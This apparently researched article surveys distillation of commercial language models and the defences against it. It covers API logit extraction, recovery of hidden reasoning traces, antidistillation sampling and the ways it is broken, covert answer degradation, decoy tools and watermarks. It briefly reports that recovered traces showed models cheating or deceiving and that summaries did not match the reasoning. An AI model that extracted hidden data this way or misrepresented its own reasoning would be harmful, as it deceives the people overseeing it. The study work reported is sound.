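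OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the top five tokens, rather than the logits themselves. It also accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer could add to the score of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fixed fifth token. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full list of logits relative to the fixed token.

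With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full last layers of these two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One suggested remedy was to forbid customers from using logit bias and probabilities in the same request, because combining them made the attack about ten times cheaper. Another was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Both remedies hinder researchers and developers who use logit bias to confine a model to certain words or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

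The stolen layer is of little use to a distiller. It reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the same outputs can also reveal a bottleneck just beneath the last layer in models that have one. The restrictions' more important effect on distillation was to remove a richer training signal than text.

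### Sampling settings, prefilled answers and length

Sampling settings such as temperature control how often a model departs from its most likely token. A distiller that sends the same prompt repeatedly can raise the temperature to get more varied answers. Carlini and colleagues also warned that unrestricted settings might leak logits over a long series of queries. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's reasoning, models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards reject any non-default value for these settings. The API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects the settings on every model, even at their default values.

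The guide lists this as a compatibility limit rather than a defence against distillation. Customers lose a way to make Claude's wording more predictable for testing or more varied for creative work. Distillers probably lose less, because Claude still samples randomly by default, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Prefill lets the customer write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. A developer might supply an opening bracket to get a reply in a format that software can read. A distiller can use prefill to steer the model towards answers it would not normally give. Prefill can also weaken antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the model's wording to spoil it as training data. Anthropic removed the feature in early 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek's API still offered it.

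Several of Anthropic's newest models also reject forced tool use, in which the customer requires the model to call a tool. Anthropic instead directs developers to structured outputs, which fix the format of a reply but not its opening words. Most legitimate uses are therefore still possible, but developers have to rewrite their software.

Limiting the length of answers is a poor defence. *DistillGuard* cut the teacher's answers to 1,024 tokens and found almost no effect on the student's mathematics score. A limit of 512 tokens lowered the student's score by 5 per cent and the teacher's by 13 per cent, so it hurt honest users more than the distiller. A limit that short would also be unworkable for current reasoning models. OpenAI advises developers new to its reasoning models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

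### Hidden and summarised reasoning

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld the full reasoning trace. OpenAI had shown only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning, "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anthropic began returning summaries with the Claude 4 models in 2025, and its *extended thinking* gave the reason as "preventing misuse".

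The companies have since made even the summaries optional. OpenAI includes them only if the customer asks, as does Google for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic shows summaries by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, but customers have to request them on newer ones. A separate model writes Claude's summaries, and some Claude models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer itself. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, whether the customer sees a summary or nothing.

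Turning summaries off by default doesn't stop a distiller, who can turn them on. OpenAI is a little stricter and may require customers to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models. The defence therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI checks its customers.

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation or a long task, so providers also send an encrypted copy of that reasoning. The customer's software cannot read the copy but returns it with the next message.

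Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported in August, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, that they had recovered hidden reasoning from models of all three companies despite the encryption. They had no originals to compare with the recovered text, but on 120 programming problems its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported. According to Weijin Research (2026), a Chinese technology publication, the cryptographer Matthew Green had told OpenAI and Anthropic about a related weakness months earlier. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

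Both companies have since tightened their handling of encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that several new Claude models now check whether the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic first imposed the rule on API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The rule applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

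Those two models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also ignore reasoning from an unconnected account. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller therefore can't easily continue its stored conversations from a new account. OpenAI also drops earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or organisation, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also drops earlier reasoning when the customer has edited the preceding conversation.

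Ordinary software that runs agents also edits conversations, often by shortening old messages to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools halfway through a task. Developers have to adapt the software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic offers its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, but using them makes developers more dependent on Anthropic.

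### What a student learns without the full trace

*DistillGuard* compares several ways of withholding or rewording the teacher's output. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. Of the 10,000 training prompts, 3,000 were on mathematics, 3,000 were on programming and 4,000 were general requests. The first three columns of figures show the student's scores after training. The last column shows how much each defence lowered the teacher's scores on the same tests, as a measure of the harm to honest users.

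| Defence | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Teacher's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
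| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers was not a useful defence. The student trained on the most heavily reworded answers did slightly better in mathematics and conversation than the one trained on the originals. The paraphrasing model also introduced errors into the teacher's code, which lowered the teacher's programming score by 9 to 12 per cent.

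Removing the reasoning more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not hurt its programming, probably because a program already contains the logic of its solution, so the student can learn from the code alone. This is a problem for providers, since coding is one of the distillers' main targets. But the programming test, HumanEval+, consists of short, self-contained functions. Reasoning may matter more in a long coding task, where the model has to decide which file to open or work out why a test failed.

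The mathematics result probably overstates the protection. Qwen3 ran with its separate reasoning mode off, so the experiment removed the working from the visible answer, whereas commercial providers hide a separate trace and still let the model show its working in the answer. The teacher's own mathematics score also fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, although deleting the working from a finished solution should not change the final answer. The deletion may have removed or damaged many final answers, and the student would then have trained on those faulty solutions.

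The student also ended up worse at mathematics than it was before training. A distiller that tested its model would notice this and discard the data, so in practice such a defence can at most prevent the student from improving.

*DistillGuard* rates each defence by dividing the defended student's score by the undefended student's. A ratio near 1 can mean that the defence failed or that the student learned little from the teacher even without it. The second explanation is a real possibility here because the student was already a capable model from the same family as the teacher. The evidence against paraphrasing, which left even the most fragile skill intact, is therefore stronger than the evidence for hiding reasoning.

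*DistillGuard* also stops training the student after fine-tuning, whereas a serious distiller would probably train it further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on small models that distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better students than either method alone.

They explain this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning was better at raising pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy. Distillation was better at raising pass@k for large k, so the student occasionally solved problems it couldn't solve before. Reinforcement learning can then reward these rare successes until they become reliable. The teacher's reasoning can therefore help even if it doesn't reach the student intact, as long as the student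 produces correct solutions often enough for reinforcement learning to reward them.

Summaries of a model's reasoning are more useful to a distiller than they look. In one study, researchers summarised the reasoning of an open teacher with 14 billion parameters, whose full traces they could see. The summaries kept the key steps and results but left out the full derivations. The researchers then reconstructed approximate traces from the summaries and final answers, and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on them. After fine-tuning, this student performed worse than one trained on the original traces. Reinforcement learning then essentially closed the gap on two sets of hard mathematics problems, although students trained on reconstructions sometimes lost more of their skill at easier problems.

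The team found much the same with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini when it compared them with traces recovered from those models. Summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6 also produced a capable student, but the team had no full traces for comparison because Google had already closed the leak. The tests used only small students and mathematical tasks, and did not include the companies' most capable models. A larger student working on harder problems might need details that a summary leaves out.

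Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a provider can safely publish a summary as long as it hides the original. The fall Anthropic reported in October may also overstate the setback to distillers, if some of them have switched to summaries. Reconstruction is cheap, and the reinforcement learning adds little expense for a company that was going to do it anyway.

Providers could also withhold the summaries, but the answer would still reveal a lot. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher and a distiller might request in the same words. Leaving out steps would hinder both, and the researcher could move to a competitor that included them. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't hinder a distiller that uses the teacher model as a grader and needs only the grade.

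Withholding answers works better in a narrow field where most customers don't need them. The cybersecurity safeguards that drove Zhipu away from Claude Fable are the best example so far, although they protected only that model.

### The case for showing the reasoning

Customers have practical reasons to want the full trace. When an agent deletes the wrong file, its reasoning may show whether it misread the instructions or misunderstood what a tool returned, and a summary may leave out the step that matters. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer complained that customers received only a summary of even the text Claude Fable 5 wrote between tool calls, and could not opt out. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers on OpenAI's developer forum reported that they sometimes received no summary even after asking for one.

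Hiding the reasoning can also expose private data. Developers often publish records of their sessions with a model, including the encrypted reasoning, which they cannot read and so cannot check for private data to remove. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 items of personal information from such records. Some of the personal information had never appeared in the user's messages.

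The recovered traces also suggest that outside researchers are missing evidence about how models behave. According to Weijin Research, the summaries did not always match the reasoning they summarised. In some cases a model had recognised a question from memory but still wrote out what looked like a full derivation. Other traces showed models trying to cheat or deceive. Jonas Geiping, one of the researchers who recovered the traces, has suggested giving all users access to the reasoning so that the vendor is not solely responsible for oversight.

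OpenAI has a reasonable argument against going that far. Its open-weight gpt-oss models provide their raw reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends using it for analysis and safety research. But it advises companies not to show the reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions. Publishing every trace might also tempt providers to train models to produce more presentable reasoning. Weijin Research points out that a model trained this way may learn to make its reasoning look safer without becoming safer, which would make the traces less useful for oversight.

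These arguments justify keeping raw reasoning from the general public, but not from everyone outside the company. Safety researchers can study gpt-oss freely, but they can learn little from its traces about how Claude or GPT-6 behaves. A provider could let vetted researchers and auditors read the full traces of its commercial models under controlled conditions. They would need far fewer traces than a distiller, so the provider could give them useful access without supplying enough to train a competitive general reasoning model.

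## Altering answers so that they train a copy badly

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible but change its wording, so that a student model trained on it learns less. Researchers call this output perturbation. If it worked well, providers could show customers full reasoning traces again without helping distillers much. But a distiller and an honest customer may send the same prompt and receive the same text, so the change has to damage training far more than the answer.

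Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, propose judging a defence by whether it lowers the student's accuracy by more percentage points than the teacher's, preferably many more. A defence that lowers both equally is no better than selling a worse model.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, described the best-known method of this kind. It intervenes each time the teacher picks a token. Normally the teacher draws the next token v with a probability proportional to

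exp( log p_T(v) / τ )

Here p_T(v) is the probability that the teacher assigns to v after the text so far, and τ is the temperature. Antidistillation sampling adds a second term:

exp( log p_T(v) / τ + λ · Δ(v) )

Δ(v) estimates how much training on token v would harm a student model's performance, and λ sets the weight given to that estimate. At λ = 0, the teacher samples tokens as usual. As λ rises, it more often picks tokens that are bad for a student, as long as they were not too unlikely already.

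The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in student of its own. It measures the stand-in's ability with a loss, ℓ, which is high when the stand-in assigns low probabilities to a set of worked solutions that the provider has kept aside. Training the stand-in on one token v moves its parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ + η · ∇log p_P(v)

where p_P(v) is the probability that the stand-in assigns to v and η is the size of the step. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The harm done by v is the resulting increase in the loss, ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ).

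Calculating this directly would take a training step and a full test of the stand-in for every token in the vocabulary, and the provider would have to repeat it for each token of each answer. For very small steps, however, the harm is close to η times the inner product of two gradients:

Δ(v) = ∇ℓ · ∇log p_P(v)

The inner product is positive when training on v pushes the parameters in a direction that raises the loss. (The factor η only changes the scale, so λ can absorb it.) The same number also measures how fast log p_P(v) rises when the parameters move in the direction of ∇ℓ, and this second reading makes the method affordable. The provider computes ∇ℓ once, in advance, and makes two copies of the stand-in. It moves one copy a small distance ε along ∇ℓ, which makes it slightly worse at the task, and moves the other the same distance the opposite way, which makes it slightly better. Then

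Δ(v) ≈ [ log p_worse(v) − log p_better(v) ] / 2ε

Running each copy once gives the estimate for every token in the vocabulary. In effect, the method promotes tokens to which the worse copy assigns a higher probability than the better copy does.

Suppose the teacher is halfway through a sum, the temperature is 1, and only "so", "then" and "snow" can come next. The figures below are invented and use ε = 0.01. The last four columns show the teacher's probabilities at different strengths.

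| Token | Better copy | Worse copy | Δ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 50% | 49% | −1.01 | 60% | 55.9% | 36.2% | 0.6% |
| then | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 30.9% | 30.0% | 2.2% |
| snow | 20% | 21% | 2.44 | 10% | 13.2% | 33.8% | 97.2% |

For "snow", log 0.21 − log 0.20 is 0.0488, and dividing by 0.02 gives 2.44. At λ = 0.5, the method multiplies the token's weight by exp(0.5 × 2.44) = 3.39, raising it from 0.10 to 0.339. The weight of "so" falls from 0.60 to 0.362, and that of "then" stays at 0.30. The three weights add up to almost exactly 1, so they are also the new probabilities.

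The teacher's certainty limits the effect. If the teacher had given "so" a probability of 99.9 per cent and split the rest evenly, the same setting would have raised "snow" to only about 0.3 per cent. The method therefore changes the text mostly at points where the teacher had several plausible continuations.

In their main experiment, Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a Qwen stand-in with 3 billion and a Llama student of similar size. The stand-in and the student came from different model families because a provider can't be sure which model a distiller will use. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student's accuracy fell from 65 to 56 per cent when the method lowered the teacher's from 90 to 89 per cent. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount did not lower the student's accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 4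 per cent loss for the teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 52 per cent to as low as 40 per cent.

The student's loss on the altered traces fell normally during training, but its loss on the held-out solutions rose. A distiller who tracked only the training loss would think that training was going well.

The method roughly doubled the computing needed to write an answer, because the stand-in was about half the teacher's size and had to run twice for each token. A smaller stand-in would add less computing. But the provider would need the extra computing for every answer it protected, and nearly all of those would go to honest customers.

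Accuracy scores also understate the damage a customer would notice. After each reasoning trace, the researchers appended the opening of a final answer and let the model write 32 more tokens, so a trace that had wandered off topic could still end in a correct answer, but a customer would have to read the wandering text. In one altered trace, the teacher correctly worked out how long a man spends with his dog each day, then filled the remaining space with the emoticon "xD". Another trace drifted from tennis balls to an unusually warm winter in Wisconsin. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that tests of such defences should measure how fluent and usable the reasoning is, as well as whether the answer is right.

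### Changing the model, the finished text or the random numbers

DOGe, short for Defensive Output Generation, fine-tunes the teacher itself so that its normal output is poor training material, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. The provider pays for this training once and doesn't have to run a stand-in for every token. But everyone who uses that version of the model gets the altered output. To give trusted customers unaltered output, a provider would have to run an unaltered version alongside it, whereas with antidistillation sampling it could set λ to zero for them.

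Trace rewriting edits the teacher's text after the teacher has finished generating it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tests two approaches. One instructs a language model to rewrite the reasoning to be less useful for distillation. The other uses gradients from a stand-in student to find the changes that would most increase a student's errors. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, rewritten traces reduced the student's accuracy to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing.

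The gradient approach had much less effect when it replaced individual tokens. Ma and colleagues suspect this was because they limited it to 30 replacements per trace, as more would have taken too long to compute. A variant that worked on the model's internal representation of the text changed over 100 tokens on average.

Rewriting happens after the teacher has solved the problem, so it can't harm the problem-solving. But honest customers no longer see the reasoning the model wrote. Someone who uses the trace to debug an agent would be reading an edited version, perhaps one designed to be hard to learn from. Customers also have to wait while the reasoning is rewritten.

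*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* changes only the random numbers that decide which token the model draws, not the model or its probabilities. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The provider groups prompts by meaning and derives each seed from the prompt's group and the number of prompts the account has already sent in that group. Each account therefore gets a new seed for every request, and its answers have exactly the same probabilities as without the defence. But if two accounts each send their fifth prompt in the same group, for example, both get the same seed.

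In the simplest case, where every request is the same, K accounts that each make T requests collect only T different answers instead of K × T. This weakens the mathematical bound on the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. The bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but here it shrinks only as 1/√T, so with 100 accounts it is ten times larger. For varied prompts, the effect depends on how many different kinds of question the task involves. Experiments on image generation, mathematics and programming confirmed that students got worse. The image test spread the requests over 50 accounts.

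Of the methods here, only this one guarantees that a customer with one account loses no answer quality. An honest company whose employees each have an account might lose a little. If ten employees asked similar questions and compared the answers, they might take agreement as confirmation when it came partly from the shared seeds.

The lossless method assumes a campaign with many accounts and a narrow target, like those Anthropic described in February. It does nothing against a single very busy account, so the provider needs other ways to detect or limit such accounts. It would probably also do less against the newer practice of relaying real users' prompts, because those prompts cover many subjects and fewer would fall into the same group.

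Ullah and Khojasteh found a way to avoid reducing the teacher's accuracy, but only for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and often return a probability for each. When they applied antidistillation sampling directly to image classifiers, it harmed the teacher more than the student. On one standard set of images, the teacher lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the student lost 5.9. They then limited the change for each image so that the most likely label never changed. This prevented any fall in the teacher's accuracy, and the student lost 17.4 points. Customers who use the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which cases a person should check, would still get distorted figures.

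This solution depends on a part of the output that most customers ignore. If a chat model returns only text, any change meant for the student also affects the text that customers read.

### Cleaning the text and asking again

Most tests of these defences assume a passive distiller that sends each prompt once and trains on the answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Lena Libon and colleagues, ETH Zurich) argues that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies what the distiller can do. The paper adds an interface profile to the query budget and the data budget. This profile covers what customers can send, how the provider processes the output and what the API returns. The paper sets no limit on what the distiller does on its own computers, because the provider can't restrict it.

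They tested antidistillation sampling with the same three models that Savani and colleagues used and 5,231 GSM8K problems, 70 per cent of the set. They concentrated on five strengths, with λ between 0.055 and 0.107, at which the teacher still solved at least 70 per cent of the problems. The method looked impressive against a passive distiller. When the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 per cent, the student's fell by about 40 per cent, leaving the student worse than if it had not used the teacher at all. But a fall in the teacher's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent triples the number of wrong answers, and few providers could impose that on all their customers.

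Libon and colleagues first cleaned the collected text with a simple program that deleted repeated characters, lines and phrases. This cleaning requires no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. At all five strengths of the defence, it significantly improved the student and made it perform better than it had without distillation.

They also had GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, mark meaningless tokens for deletion. It could only remove text, so it couldn't add reasoning of its own. Together with the first program, this reduced the student's loss to about the size of the teacher's. By Ullah and Khojasteh's test, the defence was then no better than offering a worse model.

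Cleaning the traces by throwing out those with wrong answers made only a marginal difference, and removing words to which the student model assigned low probability made the results worse when combined with deleting repeats. The distiller didn't have to reverse the alteration, since the worst damage was visible as nonsense and easy to cut out. Savani and colleagues had argued that their method would be hard to reverse because the alteration changes with every token, unlike the fixed distortion applied by earlier defences.

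A larger query budget helped the student further. The researchers resent each problem the teacher had got wrong up to twice, and removed repetition from all the answers. With about 10,500 queries, twice the number of problems, the student recovered almost completely at the defence's three weakest settings. An attacker can get extra queries by using more accounts, so limits on accounts and usage also affect how well the defence works.

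Libon and colleagues then calculated how often an honest customer would have to repeat a question to get a correct answer from the altered teacher, and allowed the distiller the same number of repeats. At the higher strengths of alteration, this was enough for a near-complete recovery. A provider can't easily solve the problem by limiting repeats, because honest customers need more of them as the alteration gets stronger.

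The result does depend on knowing which answers are wrong, which is easy with GSM8K but not with work that no program can check.

Prefill weakened the defence further. Starting every answer with "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points, and with the larger query budgets the student almost fully recovered at all five strengths. A fixed opening makes the teacher's next tokens more predictable, so the defence can change the choice of token at fewer points. Anthropic has removed prefill from its newer models, so this attack no longer works on them, but the cleaning and the repeated questions do not depend on prefill.

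At much higher strengths, cleaning and extra queries helped little, but the teacher itself was nearly useless. With λ at 0.182, it solved only 67 per cent of the problems even with 16 attempts at each.

These tests covered one defence, small models and one type of school mathematics. They don't show that DOGe, trace rewriting or the lossless method would fail in the same way. The lossless method produces normal text, so a distiller has nothing to clean up.

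### Students that adapt

A distiller can also adjust the training. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Youssef Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a contest between a teacher that alters its traces and a student that responds. A passive student gives every trace equal weight, while their adaptive student estimates how much it can learn from each one and weights them accordingly. According to Libon and colleagues, antidistillation defences are significantly less effective against the adaptive student. The adaptive method also needs no extra queries, so it creates no additional traffic for the provider to detect.

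Reinforcement learning can undo most of the damage without any special treatment of the traces. Javaheri and colleagues trained students with half a billion parameters on traces altered at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. Straight after fine-tuning, these students were clearly worse than one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the students trained at the two lower strengths had nearly caught up with it. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered traces had still helped them.

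The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher itself performed very poorly. Javaheri and colleagues think that no provider would accept even a 10 per cent loss. The student was small and the tasks were mathematical, as in their tests of summaries.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Yash Savani, one of the inventors of antidistillation sampling, describes a defence that is harder to spot. The method changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, tries to keep the whole trace coherent, and accounts for the risk of detection when choosing what to alter. A distiller can easily delete obvious nonsense but may not notice a plausible step that trains the copy badly. An honest customer may not notice it either. A distiller can also still ask again or continue with reinforcement learning.

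### Altering answers only for suspected distillers

A provider could avoid most of the harm to honest customers by altering only the answers sent to distillers. It could then use far stronger settings, since it wouldn't matter if the teacher became useless to them. QUEEN, a defence from 2025, takes this approach by tracking how sensitive a customer's queries are and distorting the model's output once they pass a threshold. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* points out the obvious way round this, which is to split the queries among so many accounts that each one looks harmless. Targeted alteration therefore can't work any better than the provider's method of detecting distillers.

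US agencies nevertheless recommended it in their September advisory. Help Net Security reports that they set out different measures for suspected and confirmed campaigns. When a provider suspects distillation, it can vary its responses, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also move the customer to a less capable model without saying so. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it can secretly alter the answers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) calls this last step the most striking of the agencies' recommendations and describes the standard for it as "high-confidence".

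Varying the style of answers is unlikely to achieve much, given that even heavy paraphrasing hardly hurt the student in *DistillGuard*. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's output. It was designed to hide facts about individual people while leaving general patterns intact, and a distiller wants the general patterns. Switching to a weaker model is more promising, because the student can't copy a skill that its new teacher lacks, and the text contains no strange words for a cleaning program to find.

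Keeping the alteration secret is meant to stop the distiller from reacting. If Anthropic had quietly sent worse answers to Alibaba's first pool of accounts instead of banning it, Alibaba might have spent time and computing power training on them. But distillers already test for such tampering, and according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they also switch automatically to other routes when a provider blocks them. A distiller can mix in questions whose answers it knows and leave when the scores drop. Secret alteration may therefore gain the provider time only until the next check.

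Anthropic appears to have used a milder form of deception in Claude Code. In March 2026, the programmer Alex Kim described a leak of the product's source code that revealed two measures. One summarises the reasoning that the model writes between tool calls. In the other, according to Libon and colleagues, the API secretly adds definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on the resulting records might learn to call tools that do not exist.

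The API added the decoys to sessions in Anthropic's own command-line program, not only to those of suspected distillers. The decoys do honest users little harm as long as Claude doesn't call one. They are probably easy to remove, because a distiller that knows which tools are real can delete the others from its records, and distillers can learn from the leak what to look for.

If the provider wrongly suspects a customer, altering the content of answers puts that customer at much greater risk than closing the account. A customer who loses an account knows about it, can appeal and can move to a competitor. If the provider secretly makes the answers worse instead, the customer keeps paying and may blame the prompts or the product. Distillers run regular quality checks, so they are more likely to notice the change than ordinary customers, who often rely on a model because checking its work would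 take too long.

The agencies' two levels of proof give such customers only limited protection. A provider would need confirmation before altering answers, but it could secretly move a customer to a weaker model on suspicion alone. A company that uses the model to review contracts or find security flaws could then miss problems that the better model would have caught.

The agencies recommend that a provider tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes the model they are using, because they could otherwise publish test results for the wrong model. To follow this advice, the provider has to know who the researchers are. Many work through ordinary accounts, and an evaluation can look a lot like distillation, with thousands of similar prompts, repeated attempts and requests for detailed reasoning.

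Altering answers can harm innocent people even when the provider has correctly identified who is copying its model. If Anthropic had deliberately put errors into the answers that Moonshot was relaying to its own customers, the errors would have reached people who did not know they were using Claude, and some could have put the faulty code into their own products. A stolen API key creates a similar problem, because the company that owns the key may still be using it.

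Banning the account, or openly switching it to a weaker model, avoids most of these harms but shows the distiller that the provider has noticed. If the provider wants to keep that secret, secretly switching the account to a weaker model and leaving its answers unaltered is safer than adding deliberate errors. The provider could also set a time limit, after which it must either ban the account or restore normal service and tell the customer what happened.

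## Marks that show up in a trained copy

Bans and altered answers only affect a distiller that is still collecting the teacher's answers, but a watermark in the teacher's text can remain useful after the student has been trained. The watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which readers can't see but the provider can detect with a secret key. A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up the same preference, and the provider can then test for it. The test may help prove that someone copied the model, although it doesn't prevent copying.

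### The green list and its test

Most research on the subject builds on a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the teacher picks each token, a program combines the preceding few tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number. The program uses this number to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the "green list" for that position. It then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, making them somewhat more likely. The green list changes whenever the preceding tokens do, so the teacher doesn't favour the same words throughout.

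Anyone with the key can rebuild the list for each position in a text and count the green tokens. In unmarked text, about a fraction γ of the tokens will be green by chance. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, give the test statistic as

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens examined and G is the number of green ones. The top line is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom line is the standard deviation expected from chance.

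Suppose the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and the provider examines 10,000 tokens. It expects 2,500 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 × 10,000), or 43.3. If it finds 2,700, the z-score is 200 ÷ 43.3, or about 4.6. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a surplus at least that large, is about two in a million.

With only 1,000 tokens, of which 27 per cent were again green, z would be 1.5 and the p-value about 0.07, which is weak evidence. A student's preference for green tokens is usually much weaker than its teacher's, so the provider may have to examine hundreds of thousands of tokens.

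SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind, draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament. In each round, every candidate gets a score of 0 or 1 based on the key and the preceding tokens, and the candidate with the higher score wins. The detector averages these scores over a text. The average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

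### Whether the student inherits the mark

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to generate 100,000 instruction-answer pairs with a green-list watermark. They mixed these in various proportions with unmarked pairs from the same model and fine-tuned an older Llama model on each mixture. The watermark did not significantly affect the students' performance.

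The amount of marked data needed for a clear result depended on whether the tester had the student's weights and whether they had kept the text the student was trained on.

| Access to the student | Tester has the training text | Tester does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1% marked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |
| API only | 1% marked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

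If the student's weights are open, the tester runs marked text through the student and checks at each position whether it favours green tokens. If the student is available only through an API, the tester has to collect the student's own answers. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens this way and scored 600,000 of them.

A provider that has linked a campaign's accounts and kept their exchanges is therefore much better placed to detect its marks in a student model. The records needn't closely match the student's training data. With open weights and 5 per cent of the training data marked, the p-value was still around 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1 per cent of the tester's text had been in the training set.

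Five per cent of the training set was only 5,000 pairs. But all the mixtures were the same size, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the absolute number of marked pairs matters. A distiller with a set as large as R1's 800,000 examples could include 5,000 marked ones and keep their share below 1 per cent.

How well a student model inherits the mark also depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama student on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs and tested its output a million tokens at a time. The table gives the median p-values.

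| Preceding tokens used | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

When a watermark's bias depends on more preceding tokens, the student has to learn a separate preference for each combination of them, and it sees most combinations too rarely to do so. Using fewer tokens makes the bias easier to notice, and with none, the teacher favours the same words everywhere. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* (2023) similarly found that students needed many more examples to learn marks that distorted the text less. A watermark designed to be unobtrusive may therefore be a poor way to detect distillation.

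### Antidistillation fingerprinting

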